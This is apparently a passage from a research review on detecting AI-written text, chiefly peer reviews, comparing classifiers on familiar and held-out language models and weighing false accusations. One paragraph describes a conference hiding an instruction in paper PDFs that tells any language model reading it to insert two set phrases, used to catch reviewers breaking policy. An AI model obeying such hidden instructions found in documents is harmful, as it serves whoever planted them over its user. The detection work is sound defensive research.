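Adding features can make a classifier worse. On new domains with text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the classifier with all 284 features had a macro-F1 of 81.1%, while one with only the three lexical richness measures reached 89.4%. Developers would have trouble discovering this from their usual tests, which train and test on the same model family. When El Attar and colleagues ran such tests, removing lexical richness slightly improved the results for OpenAI's models and for GLM, a Chinese family. A developer who chose features by those results would have discarded the only group of features that helped with every unfamiliar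 family.

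## Does restricting detection to scientific peer reviews close the gap?

Peer reviews look like a favourable case for a supervised classifier. They all assess research papers for the same kinds of reader, and most contain a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. A classifier trained and used only on reviews avoids the change of domain that led the best detector in *MAGE* to flag 62% of human texts. A fixed format might also reduce the differences in style between language models, so that a classifier trained on some models would recognise text from the rest.

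Saha and colleagues tested this idea and concluded that supervised classifiers "fail to generalize" beyond the models whose reviews they were trained on, but their figures are more mixed. The better of their two classifiers worked almost as well on some unfamiliar models as on familiar ones and much worse on others, and neither a model's age nor its developer predicted how well the classifier would work on it.

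### Five degrees of AI involvement

The researchers started with 3,499 human-written reviews of 1,086 papers from machine learning and language processing conferences between 2013 and 2017. Language models then wrote or polished reviews of the same papers, so the human and AI reviews cover the same topics. The dataset has five levels of AI involvement.

| Level | What the language model received |
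|---|---|
| Human-written | Nothing |
| AI-polished | A human review, with instructions to improve the wording and keep the content |
| AI-generated from key points | The paper, the conference's reviewing guidelines and the main points of a human review |
| AI-generated with an elaborate prompt | The paper, the guidelines and general advice on good reviewing |
| AI-generated with a basic prompt | The paper and the guidelines |

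Under rules that allow AI only for polishing, human-written and AI-polished reviews are acceptable, and the three AI-generated kinds are violations. The reviews generated from key points are debatable because a person supplied the opinions. Saha and colleagues still count them as violations because the models had access to the paper and expanded an average of 163 words of notes into 679 words of review.

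An easy subset covers all the papers and uses reviews by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with one prompt per level. A hard subset covers 158 papers but uses reviews by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B, with four or five prompts per level. For example, some of these prompts ask for an expert's critical review and others ask for a strictly impartial one.

The two classifiers are the boosted trees on 38 stylometric features and the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa described earlier. Each assigns one of the five levels, and any of the three AI-generated levels counts as a flag, so flagging does not depend on a threshold set to give a chosen false positive rate.

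### Familiar models

Both classifiers did well when the training and test reviews came from the same models and prompts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of review that they flagged as AI-generated.

| Classifier and subset | Human-written | AI-polished | Key points | Elaborate prompt | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric, easy | 1.1 | 1.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| RoBERTa, easy | 0.0 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
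| Stylometric, hard | 0.0 | 4.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 99.1 |
| RoBERTa, hard | 0.0 | 1.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

RoBERTa missed almost no AI-written reviews, and it flagged fewer polished reviews than either commercial detector in the study. If reviewers used only the models and prompts in the study, training on peer reviews would nearly solve the problem, though RoBERTa would still wrongly flag about 14 of every 1,000 polished reviews.

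### One model held out at a time

Saha and colleagues then held out each of the five models in the hard subset in turn. These are the percentages that the stylometric classifier flagged:

| Held-out model | Human-written | AI-polished | Key points | Elaborate prompt | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 3.7 | 76.2 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
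| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 52.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0 | 11.0 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 88.0 |

And these are RoBERTa's:

| Held-out model | Human-written | AI-polished | Key points | Elaborate prompt | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 4.6 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
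| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The stylometric classifier's true positive rate, averaged over the three kinds of AI-generated review, falls from 97% on models it was trained on to 81% on held-out ones. RoBERTa's falls from nearly 100% to 97%. Llama accounts for most of the drop in both cases. When Llama is left out of training, the stylometric classifier misses about half or more of Llama's reviews, depending on the prompt, and RoBERTa misses 8% to 14%.

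The stylometric classifier missed many of Llama's reviews mainly because Llama was left out of training, not because the reviews are inherently hard to detect. When the five models were included in training, it caught an average of 99.1% of their basic-prompt reviews. If each model supplied a fifth of these, the classifier caught at least 95.5% of Llama's, because even if all the misses were Llama's, they would amount to only 5 × 0.9 = 4.5% of Llama's reviews. Leaving Llama out of training therefore lowered the detection rate by at least 50 percentage points.

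The same arithmetic applies to Qwen, where the problem was false flags on polished reviews. With Qwen in the training data, RoBERTa flagged 1.4% of all polished reviews, so it flagged at most 5 × 1.4 = 7% of those Qwen polished. With Qwen left out, it flagged 11.5% of them, so at least 4.5 points of that rate come from the omission. The stylometric classifier could have flagged up to 21.5% even with Qwen in the training data, so its 11.0% rate without Qwen may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. Qwen may rewrite more heavily than the other models, since GPTZero, a commercial detector, also had its highest error rate on reviews Qwen polished.

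### Is "fail to generalize" a fair summary?

The claim that classifiers fail on models they were not trained on is too strong for RoBERTa. It detected over 95% of every kind of AI-generated review from four of the five held-out models, and it flagged no human-written review in any of the tests. It did almost exactly as well on GPT-5 as on familiar models. The claim fits the stylometric classifier better, but that classifier still detected at least 93% of the reviews from GPT-5 and Gemma.

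Judging RoBERTa only by the AI reviews it caught would be too generous, though. It falsely flagged reviews polished by Gemini at over three times its rate on familiar text, and those polished by Qwen at about eight times that rate. It also missed reviews written by Llama, so it had problems with three of the five models. In their detailed discussion, which is more accurate than their summary, Saha and colleagues write that the classifier generalises well to some models but that its performance can degrade unpredictably on others.

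A user could not have predicted the failures from the models' release dates or developers. The oldest of the five models is Llama 3.1, from July 2024, and the newest is GPT-5, from August 2025. Training on the newer models failed to cover Llama 3.1, contrary to the pattern that David reported. Having a model from the same developer in the training pool did not predict better detection either. Gemini and Gemma, both from Google, each had the other in the pool, while GPT-5 had no relative among the other four, yet RoBERTa did better on GPT-5 than on Gemini.

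RoBERTa's errors follow a pattern within each model. It tended to score Llama's text as too human, so it missed AI-generated reviews but hardly ever flagged polished ones. With Qwen it erred the other way. A lower threshold might catch many of the missed Llama reviews, and a higher one might spare many of the reviews that Qwen polished, but a conference would need to know which model was used to choose between them. The stylometric classifier had more misses and more false flags on Qwen, and moving its threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

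### How far five models and 158 papers can support this

The held-out tests are small. The percentages fit 150 reviews per model for the basic prompts and 120 for the elaborate ones, as 30 test papers would give with five basic and four elaborate prompts. The loss is real, but its size is uncertain. On 120 reviews, RoBERTa's 87.5% for Llama has an uncertainty range of roughly 80% to 92%, and the true range is wider because reviews of the same paper are not independent.

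Thirty papers would have only about 100 human-written reviews, so the stylometric classifier's 1.0% false positive rate is probably a single review. With a sample that small, RoBERTa's zero false positives are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The five zeros in its table add little evidence if they come from the same 100 reviews.

Five models are also too few to estimate precisely how often detection will fail badly on a new one. If Llama and Qwen count as bad failures, the rate is two in five, but even if the five were a random sample of the models reviewers might use, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

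The held-out models received the same prompts as the models in the training data, which makes the test easier than real use. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tests its detector on unfamiliar models, first with the original prompts and then with new ones. The detector combines statistics of the text with a comparison between the review's claims and those in AI-written reviews of the same paper. Its recall on AI-generated reviews (the share it labelled correctly) fell from 91% to 67% on three unfamiliar families of models. New prompts lowered it only to 65%, so the model mattered far more than the prompt in that experiment.

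More unusual ways of producing a review may affect detection more. In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on reviews from three scientific fields and tested it on reviews from two public reviewing agents. It detected all 25 reviews from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer but only one of ten from Google Deep Review. Ten reviews is a very small sample, and the test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar model from that of an unfamiliar procedure.

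The polished reviews in the dataset also stay unusually close to the human drafts. Saha and colleagues gave the models only the draft, told them to preserve its content, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. When they relaxed these safeguards, by attaching the paper under review or setting a generous word limit, the models often added criticisms of their own. Not all real reviewers will be so careful, so classifiers may flag a larger share of polished reviews in practice than in the dataset.

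Finally, the human reviews date from 2017 or earlier. Conferences have since changed their review forms, so a false positive rate measured on those reviews may not hold for reviews written in 2026.

### What a narrow domain removes and what it leaves

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between single models more clearly in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa on reviews from each of three models and set the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on human reviews, though the actual rates were between 0.9% and 1.4%. The table gives the true positive rates.

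| Classifier trained on | Reviews by GPT-4o | Reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.9% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3% | 3.5% | 100% |

Every text here is a peer review from one of two machine-learning conferences, yet the classifier trained on Claude detected nearly all of GPT-4o's reviews and almost none of Gemini's. It flagged Gemini's reviews only slightly more often than human ones. At a stricter target false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 95.9% of GPT-4o's reviews and 2.7% of Gemini's.

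The average across the six pairs of different models is 71%, compared with 70% in David's grids, which mixed academic writing with stories and news. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different models and David compared only models from the same company. Still, there is no sign that restricting the classifier to reviews made it transfer better. The result on familiar models did improve, to 100% here from averages of 97% and 90% in David's two families.

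The earlier invented example, in which each model has one habit of its own and all models share one weaker feature, shows how this can happen. Suppose the texts in a narrow domain are so alike in purpose and subject that the natural variation in every feature halves, while the average differences between human and AI text stay the same. Each difference is then twice as large relative to that variation.

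| Classifier | Model 1 caught, broad domain | Model 2 caught, broad domain | Model 1 caught, narrow domain | Model 2 caught, narrow domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on model 1 | 80% | 2% | almost 100% | 5% |
| Shared feature only | 9% | 9% | 37% | 37% |

The narrow domain makes the shared feature much more useful, but a classifier trained on model 1 still gives most weight to that model's habit. Its results become nearly perfect on text from model 1 but hardly change on text from other models. A developer who sees only the results for model 1 could conclude that the narrow domain has solved the problem.

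A narrow domain can remove variation in topic and genre. Duarte and colleagues applied their detector, without retraining, to reviews from a medical-imaging conference, and it did as well as it had on machine-learning reviews, the kind it was trained on, or slightly better. By contrast, its recall had dropped 24 points on an unfamiliar family of models. The change of field was small, though, since most papers at the medical-imaging conference also use deep learning.

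Scientific reviews vary across fields. The reviews that Li and colleagues collected cover machine learning, the journal *Nature Communications*, and psychology and social science papers in the journal *PeerJ*. When they left one of these three groups out of training, their detector's score on the omitted group fell by 6 to 9 points. "Peer review" may therefore be too broad a domain, and a conference would have to train its detector on reviews from its own field to get the full benefit.

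Li and colleagues ran their RoBERTa classifier unchanged on another collection of machine-learning paper reviews, assembled by Saha and colleagues. The AI text in that collection came from models absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier distinguished human-written, polished and AI-generated reviews with a macro-F1 score of 67%. The two collections also differed in their human reviews and prompts, so the score can't be attributed to the models alone.

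### What a conference can do without knowing the model

Suppose a conference receives 600 human-written reviews, 300 polished ones and 100 AI-generated ones, and all the AI text comes from a single model. Based on the figures for RoBERTa, the outcomes would differ greatly depending on which model produced that text.

| Model that reviewers used | AI-generated reviews caught | Polished reviews flagged | Share of flags that are right |
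|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar models, on average | 100 | 4 | 96% |
| Llama, if unfamiliar | 89 | 1 | 99% |
| Qwen, if unfamiliar | 100 | 35 | 74% |

With Qwen, about one in four accused reviewers would be innocent. The organisers would see 135 flags instead of 104, but they could not tell whether the classifier was making more mistakes or more reviewers were cheating. They could generate test reviews with popular models before the deadline, but the tests would cover only the models and prompts they thought of.

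Which errors matter depends on the conference's policy. If a conference bans language models altogether, a flag on a polished review is no longer a false accusation, although undetected use remains a problem. If it permits polishing, the classifier has to distinguish polished reviews from AI-generated ones, even though both contain a model's wording. The two-label detectors in *SnapJudge* were trained on scientific papers by people and 15 language models. They caught nearly all the AI-generated reviews in the dataset and flagged no human-written ones, but they also flagged 22% to 46% of the polished reviews in the easy subset. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the detectors flagged at most 1% of polished reviews, the best detector caught only 57% of the AI-generated reviews in the easy subset and 12% in the hard one.

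The ICLR 2026 conference used detectors without treating their results as proof. Its rules, restated during the review period (ICLR, 2025), required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for its output. In a retrospective, ICLR (2026) called the accuracy of detectors "far from perfect". The organisers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. They told area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, only about reviews that both detectors labelled as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this label as one sign of a low-quality review.

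Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags, but perhaps not by much when they were not trained on the model that was used. The stylometric classifier and RoBERTa work very differently, yet each wrongly flagged about 11% of the reviews Qwen polished when Qwen was held out of training. Requiring both to agree would lower that rate to 1.3% if their errors were independent, but would leave it at about 11% if they erred on the same reviews.

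Estimates for a whole conference have the same uncertainty. Pangram estimated that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews (15,899) were fully AI-generated, but Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help. Duarte and colleagues ran two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from the conference. Their own detector labelled 5% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while Pangram's EditLens model labelled 24%. Without true labels, they could not tell which figure was more accurate.

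ICML 2026 punished violations of its policy on language models in peer review without using general AI-text detectors. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that a single rule would have alienated many reviewers, so the conference had one group that agreed not to use language models at all and another that could use them for tasks such as polishing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They put the probability of even one false flag in the no-AI group at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. The method found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, and the conference rejected 497 papers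 as a result.

This method also depends on the model, since some models ignore the instruction. Success rates were above 80% for most models the organisers tried. A reviewer who knows about the trick can also easily avoid it. An unfamiliar model can cause the method to miss violations, but it doesn't make an honest reviewer's text more likely to contain the two phrases, and a model that polishes a draft without seeing the PDF never receives the instruction. A conference that can't know which models its reviewers use could reasonably base penalties on this kind of evidence and use a classifier's flag only as a reason to read the review more closely.

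## What else can a narrow scientific domain offer a detector?

Besides peer reviews, researchers have trained detectors on scientific papers and abstracts. Some of these detectors are almost perfect on text from ChatGPT, but the tests rarely include models from other companies. Peer review also offers evidence that most domains lack, because the organisers have the paper under review. They can ask language models to review it and compare the results with a suspicious review. Methods based on this comparison seem to depend less on one model's style, but in one test they wrongly flagged more human-written reviews than an ordinary text classifier did.

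### Scientific papers and ChatGPT

Chemists at the University of Kansas built an early detector for scientific prose. In *Distinguishing academic science writing from humans or ChatGPT with over 99% accuracy*, Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023) collected 64 Perspectives articles from the journal *Science*, in which scientists comment on new research. They had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write 128 short essays on the same topics. They compared the two sets by hand and chose 20 features to tell them apart. For example, the human paragraphs were longer, varied more in sentence length, and more often contained parentheses or words such as "however" and "but". They used XGBoost to classify each paragraph, then gave each document the label that most of its paragraphs received.

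On 60 new human articles and 120 new ChatGPT essays, the detector mislabeled 8% of paragraphs, but the majority vote still labeled every document correctly. Even with no false positives among the 60 human articles, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

All the AI text came from GPT-3.5, and Desaire and colleagues described their contribution as a method, not a universal model. The prompts may also have made detection easier. A typical prompt asked for a summary of 300 to 400 words, which could have encouraged the short paragraphs that the detector relied on.

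In a follow-up, *Accurately detecting AI text when ChatGPT is told to write like a chemist*, Desaire, Chua and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to the introductions of chemistry papers. According to Scientific American's *‘ChatGPT Detector’ Catches AI-Generated Papers with Unprecedented Accuracy*, they trained the detector on 100 published introductions and 200 by GPT-3.5. The detector recognised all the new introductions that GPT-3.5 wrote from a paper's title and 98% of those written from an abstract, and it did equally well on GPT-4, a newer model. Chemistry World reported that it correctly classified 92% to 98% of the introductions from three journals absent from the training data.

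The detector here was not trained on GPT-4 text, and its performance barely dropped on it. But GPT-4 is the direct successor of GPT-3.5. David's GPT-3.5 detector also did well on GPT-4o but badly on o4-mini, so this result doesn't guarantee good results on other OpenAI models, let alone on Claude or Gemini.

The chemistry detector also failed to identify real university newspaper articles as human writing. Newspaper paragraphs are usually short, and the detector treats short paragraphs as a sign of ChatGPT. The failure is consistent with Xia and colleagues' finding that detectors trained on abstracts transfer poorly to news.

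### Estimating how many papers contain AI text

Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024), in *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, tested a similar detector on a much larger sample of human writing. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of 5,000 introductions from ten journals in 2022. It caught more than 85% of introductions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote from prompts not used in training, but only about 30% of human introductions whose grammar ChatGPT had edited.

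They then ran the detector on recent papers and estimated that authors had used ChatGPT to write or significantly edit 1% to 3% of the introductions. An estimate like this depends on how well the detector works on whatever models the authors used:

share of AI texts = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the *International Journal of Molecular Sciences*, for instance, the detector flagged 1.1% of introductions from early 2023 and 2.3% of those from late 2023. Desaire and colleagues treated the early flags as false positives. If the true positive rate is 85%, the share of AI texts in late 2023 is (2.3 − 1.1) / (85 − 1.1), or 1.4%. If the rate is 30%, as it is for grammar edits, the share is 4.2%. Desaire and colleagues measured the true positive rate only on OpenAI's models. If many authors used a model that the detector usually misses, the real share would be higher still, and we could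 not tell from the number of flags.

### Newer tests on abstracts

Later tests on abstracts leave the same question open. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) reports accuracies of 96.9% to 99.6% in distinguishing abstracts revised by GPT from unrevised ones, but the classifiers were trained on GPT's revisions, so these results don't show how well they would detect revisions by other models.

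Sandhan and colleagues trained several detectors on RAID, which covers eight domains and 11 models, and tested them on CHEAT, a collection of human and ChatGPT-written academic abstracts. A fine-tuned BERT caught 99% of the AI abstracts but wrongly flagged 46% of the human ones. Another detector used contrastive training, which moves the vectors of two texts closer together if they have the same label and further apart if they don't. It caught 98% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones.

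Sandhan and colleagues attribute this success to the arXiv abstracts in *RAID*, which resemble those in CHEAT. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT was trained on the same abstracts. The two detectors also used different encoders and training methods. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, caught 99.5% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the human ones. ChatGPT's abstracts therefore seem easy to detect, and BERT's problem was with the human writing. *RAID* includes text from ChatGPT, so this mainly tests detectors on a new collection of texts, not on an unfamiliar generator.

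### Giving a detector the paper under review

If a language model wrote a review with the paper in its prompt, a zero-shot detector should be able to predict the review's words more easily when it is also given the paper. Saha and colleagues tried this by adding each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion to the scoring model's input.

The results improved only slightly. On reviews written from basic prompts in the hard subset, the simplest detector, which uses the probability of the text directly, caught 60%, up from 46%. But it also flagged 4.2% of the polished reviews, up from none. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of alternative wordings, rose from 72% to 75%, but its false positive rate on polished reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. Binoculars didn't improve. A likely reason for the extra false flags is that human reviewers write about the paper too,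 so the paper also makes their words more predictable.

### Comparing a review with AI reviews of the same paper

Yu and colleagues use the paper differently in their method, Anchor. They give it to a language model with a simple, generic prompt and call the resulting review an anchor. An embedding model then turns the anchor and the review being tested into vectors, *a* and *b*, and the method calculates their cosine similarity:

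similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Anchor flags the review if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using reviews whose authorship they know. Since they don't know which model a reviewer might have used, they generate anchors with several models and flag a review if it is too similar to any of them. Each additional anchor makes it more likely that a human-written review will be falsely flagged, so the thresholds have to account for the number of anchors.

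The table compares Anchor's true positive rates with those of Binoculars, the best of the 18 existing detectors in the study. The actual false positive rates on human reviews were close to the targets, at 0.1% to 0.2% and 1.0% to 1.3%.

| Reviews by | Anchor, 0.1% target FPR | Binoculars, 0.1% target FPR | Anchor, 1% target FPR | Binoculars, 1% target FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 17.1% | 88.8% | 45.2% |
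| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 61.5% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 43.5% | 81.8% | 77.0% |

Anchor works about equally well on all three models. The same team's RoBERTa classifiers, each trained on one model, caught from 3.5% to 99.9% of another model's reviews at a similar false positive rate. This comparison overstates Anchor's advantage if one of the anchors came from the same model as the review.

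An earlier paper by Yu and colleagues (2024) tested anchors on reviews from a different model. At a 5% false positive rate, an anchor from GPT-4o caught 97% of GPT-4o's reviews, while one from Llama 3.1 caught 92% of them. On Llama's reviews, the Llama anchor caught 89% and the GPT-4o anchor 82%. Using the other model's anchor lowered the detection rate by only five to seven percentage points. But the test covered just two models, and a conference could hardly accept a 5% false positive rate. The losses could be larger at 0.1%.

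Similarity probably transfers better than style because models make similar points about the same paper. Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews of five papers and found that GPT-4o's reviews repeated much the same generic criticisms. The human reviewers usually referred to particular sections, tables or results, and often to earlier research. Similarity to AI reviews of the same paper could therefore be the kind of strong shared feature that helps a detector work on new models. The method is also easy to update, because a conference can generate anchor reviews with a new model as soon as it comes out, without retraining a classifier.

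Whether Anchor flags a review depends partly on where the review's opinions come from. When GPT-4.1 wrote reviews from a human reviewer's bullet points, without seeing the paper, Anchor flagged only 19% of them at a target false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 3% of human reviews after minimal AI editing, 5% after moderate editing, 10% after extensive editing and 82% after the heaviest editing. For a conference that permits polishing, these are mostly the right decisions. But even with moderate editing, honest reviewers are flagged at five times the target rate.

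### Forty-five reference reviews

Saha and colleagues tested the idea with many more reference reviews and newer models. GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B each wrote five reviews of every paper under each of three prompts, for a total of 45 references per paper. The researchers then compared a review with each reference by cosine similarity, as in Anchor, by the share of the review's short word sequences that have a close match in the reference, and by the share of the review's key points that do.

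Average similarity rose steadily with the amount of AI involvement, but the ranges overlapped heavily. Many polished reviews were as similar to the references as fully AI-generated ones. To see whether all 45 scores together could separate them, the researchers sorted the scores by size and trained XGBoost on the sorted list. Sorting prevents the classifier from relying on similarity to a particular reference. The table shows the percentage of each kind of review that the classifier flagged as AI-generated.

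| Measure of similarity | Human-written | AI-polished | Key points | Elaborate prompt | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 4.0 | 8.2 | 90.8 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Matching word sequences | 2.0 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Matching key points | 3.0 | 4.4 | 88.9 | 97.7 | 98.8 |

The classifier caught nearly all the reviews that models wrote without human input, but it wrongly flagged honest reviewers more often than the fine-tuned RoBERTa did. When tested with models it had been trained on, RoBERTa flagged no human-written reviews and 1.4% of polished ones.

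The differences between the three measures are less certain. If the test included about 100 human-written reviews, as the whole-number percentages suggest, 4.0% is four reviews and 2.0% is two. With four false flags, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

Human reviews could resemble the references because both people and language models are likely to point out when a paper lacks an obvious experiment. Saha and colleagues suspect that embeddings also fail to capture the differences in reasoning and argument that distinguish human reviews. They report one detection rate for each kind of review, not for each model, so the test doesn't show whether the method works less well on models that supplied none of the references.

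The key-point reviews help explain Anchor's low detection rate on reviews written from bullet points. The models were given both a person's key points and the paper, and the classifier flagged 89% to 94% of the reviews they wrote. Access to the paper probably let the models add their own opinions, although the two studies also used different models and classifiers.

### Comparing individual claims

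Sem-Detect, by Duarte and colleagues, breaks a review into separate claims and compares them with the claims in three AI reviews that give the same paper the same rating. It does this because a single similarity score for the whole review would mix its opinions with its wording and topic. It keeps only judgements, suggestions and questions. It then reduces the comparisons to a fixed set of statistics and combines these with four measures of how predictable the text is.

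PeerReveal, by Li and colleagues, uses the same kinds of claims and the same four measures, but keeps a vector for every claim instead of computing summary statistics. It trains a small transformer to find useful patterns in these vectors. An average can hide such patterns. Suppose two of a review's four claims have a similarity of 0.9 to the references and two have 0.3, while in another review all four have 0.6. Both reviews average 0.6, although the first contains two claims that nearly match an AI review.

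The transformer processes the references separately from the review, so their vectors are the same whichever review is being tested. The vectors for the review's claims take in information from the references, from each other and from the four measures. A summary vector then combines everything, and the detector calculates two probabilities from it: *a*, that the review is AI-generated, and *b*, that a model rewrote it if it isn't. The three possible labels get

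P(AI-generated) = a, P(AI-rewritten) = (1 − a) × b, P(human-written) = (1 − a) × (1 − b).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.75, for example, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the detector labels the review AI-rewritten.

Li and colleagues trained both detectors on the same machine-learning reviews. The table shows their macro-F1 scores, averaged over the three labels.

| Test reviews | Sem-Detect | PeerReveal |
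|---|---|---|
| Familiar models and prompts | 84.1 | 96.0 |
| Unfamiliar models | 71.6 | 93.1 |
| Unfamiliar models and prompts | 69.2 | 88.0 |
| New ways of producing reviews | 34.4 | 48.1 |

Sem-Detect lost 12.5 points on unfamiliar models, while PeerReveal lost only 2.9. Both detectors can use the paper, so access to it doesn't by itself close the generalisation gap. Generalisation also depends on what the detector learns from the comparison. When the prompts changed as well, PeerReveal lost another five points, more than it had lost from the change of models.

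### A harder test set

The last row of the table comes from PeerShift, a test set that Li and colleagues built to include ways of generating reviews that developers might not anticipate. It has 5,430 reviews from machine learning, *Nature Communications* and *PeerJ*, split equally among the three labels. The researchers varied which evidence a model uses and how it reaches a judgement. For the rewritten reviews, the model reconstructed a human review from notes instead of polishing the original text.

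With three equally common labels, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 33, so Sem-Detect's 34.4 on the machine-learning part is hardly better than chance. PeerReveal's 48.1 is far below its score on unfamiliar models. A test that changes only the model can therefore make a detector look much better than it is. But Li and colleagues selected the procedures partly because existing detectors did badly on them, so these scores reflect difficult cases rather than typical reviews.

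They then trained the detectors on reviews from all three fields and, in another version, added harder examples written by a small language model. The scores are for all of PeerShift.

| Detector | Trained on three fields | With harder examples added |
|---|---|---|
| PeerReveal | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Sem-Detect | 51.5 | 56.2 |

The harder examples helped RoBERTa even more than PeerReveal. RoBERTa reads only the review, but when trained on these examples it did better than PeerReveal trained without them. Better training data therefore improved detection about as much as the more elaborate detector did. On the machine-learning part alone, PeerReveal's score rose from 48.1 to 58.7 with training on three fields, and to 80.0 with the harder examples.

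However, PeerShift wasn't completely new to these detectors. Li and colleagues chose the final version of each one using reviews they had produced by the same procedures as the test set, but for other papers. A conference would have no such reviews for a procedure that nobody had anticipated.

Macro-F1 also does not show that PeerReveal is weaker than RoBERTa at strict thresholds. With a 1% false positive rate on human-written and AI-rewritten reviews combined, PeerReveal caught 61% of the AI-generated reviews and RoBERTa caught 73%, although PeerReveal had the higher AUROC (0.98 against 0.89). A conference that cares most about avoiding false accusations might therefore prefer RoBERTa, the simpler detector.

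With its normal labels, PeerReveal caught 91% of the AI-generated reviews, but it labelled 1.7% of human-written and 8.4% of rewritten reviews as AI-generated. If a conference received reviews like those in PeerShift, with 600 human-written, 300 rewritten and 100 AI-generated, PeerReveal would flag about 127 of them, and only 72% of the flagged reviews would be AI-generated.

### Results on other researchers' reviews

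The advantage of comparing claims nearly disappeared on reviews that other teams had collected, which are the more realistic tests. On Saha and colleagues' data, PeerReveal trained with the harder examples had a macro-F1 of 67.8, and RoBERTa trained without them had 66.6. When PeerReveal was also trained without them, it scored 62.9, below RoBERTa. On PeerPrism, PeerReveal scored 78.2 and the better version of RoBERTa scored 77.8.

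PeerReveal did have a clear advantage on reviews from Google Deep Review, the public reviewing agent that RoBERTa mostly failed to detect. It detected all ten reviews, compared with four when trained without the harder examples. With only ten reviews, though, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

The extra evidence also takes work to produce. RoBERTa needs only the text of a review, while PeerReveal needs three AI reviews of the paper for each rating its reviewers gave, and a program to extract the claims from all of them. On Saha and colleagues' data, this work improved macro-F1 by 1.2 points.

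## Does training on more models close the gap?

PeerReveal gained about as much from harder training examples as from its more elaborate design, so changing the training data might help narrow the gap. The simplest approach is to collect text from as many generators as possible. Researchers have also tried training methods that favour features shared across generators, combining several detectors, and retraining after each new model release. Commercial detectors such as Pangram train on far larger collections and catch nearly all ordinary text from recent models. But outsiders don't know which generators supplied the training text, so they can't tell whether these products can handle unfamiliar models or were trained on the ones in the tests.

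### Pooling several generators

Training on more models helps a classifier detect a new model's text if the training set includes similar text. In the invented example where each model has its own habit, training on two models instead of one barely improved detection of a third. Real models have more in common. When Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on peer reviews from one model, it detected an average of 71% of reviews by the others. When Saha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on four models, it detected 97% of reviews by a fifth. The two studies used different models, prompts and rules for flagging, so the larger training set probably explains some of the 26-point difference, but not all of it.

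Pooling might also harm detection of the models already covered. David trained "universal" detectors on all four OpenAI models, on all four Claude models, and on all eight together. These detectors used a larger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and a second round of training that focused on difficult texts, such as the human writing that scored as most AI-like. The threshold allowed an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1% in David's grids. The table gives the mean TPR, with the results of the three training runs in brackets, from lowest to highest.

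| Text from | Trained on OpenAI models | Trained on OpenAI and Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% (11.4, 21.6, 68.3) | 36.2% (4.7, 15.9, 88.0) |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% (57.9, 65.5, 95.4) | 38.0% (7.7, 16.4, 90.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7% (26.6, 32.4, 69.0) | 33.1% (3.0, 18.6, 77.6) |
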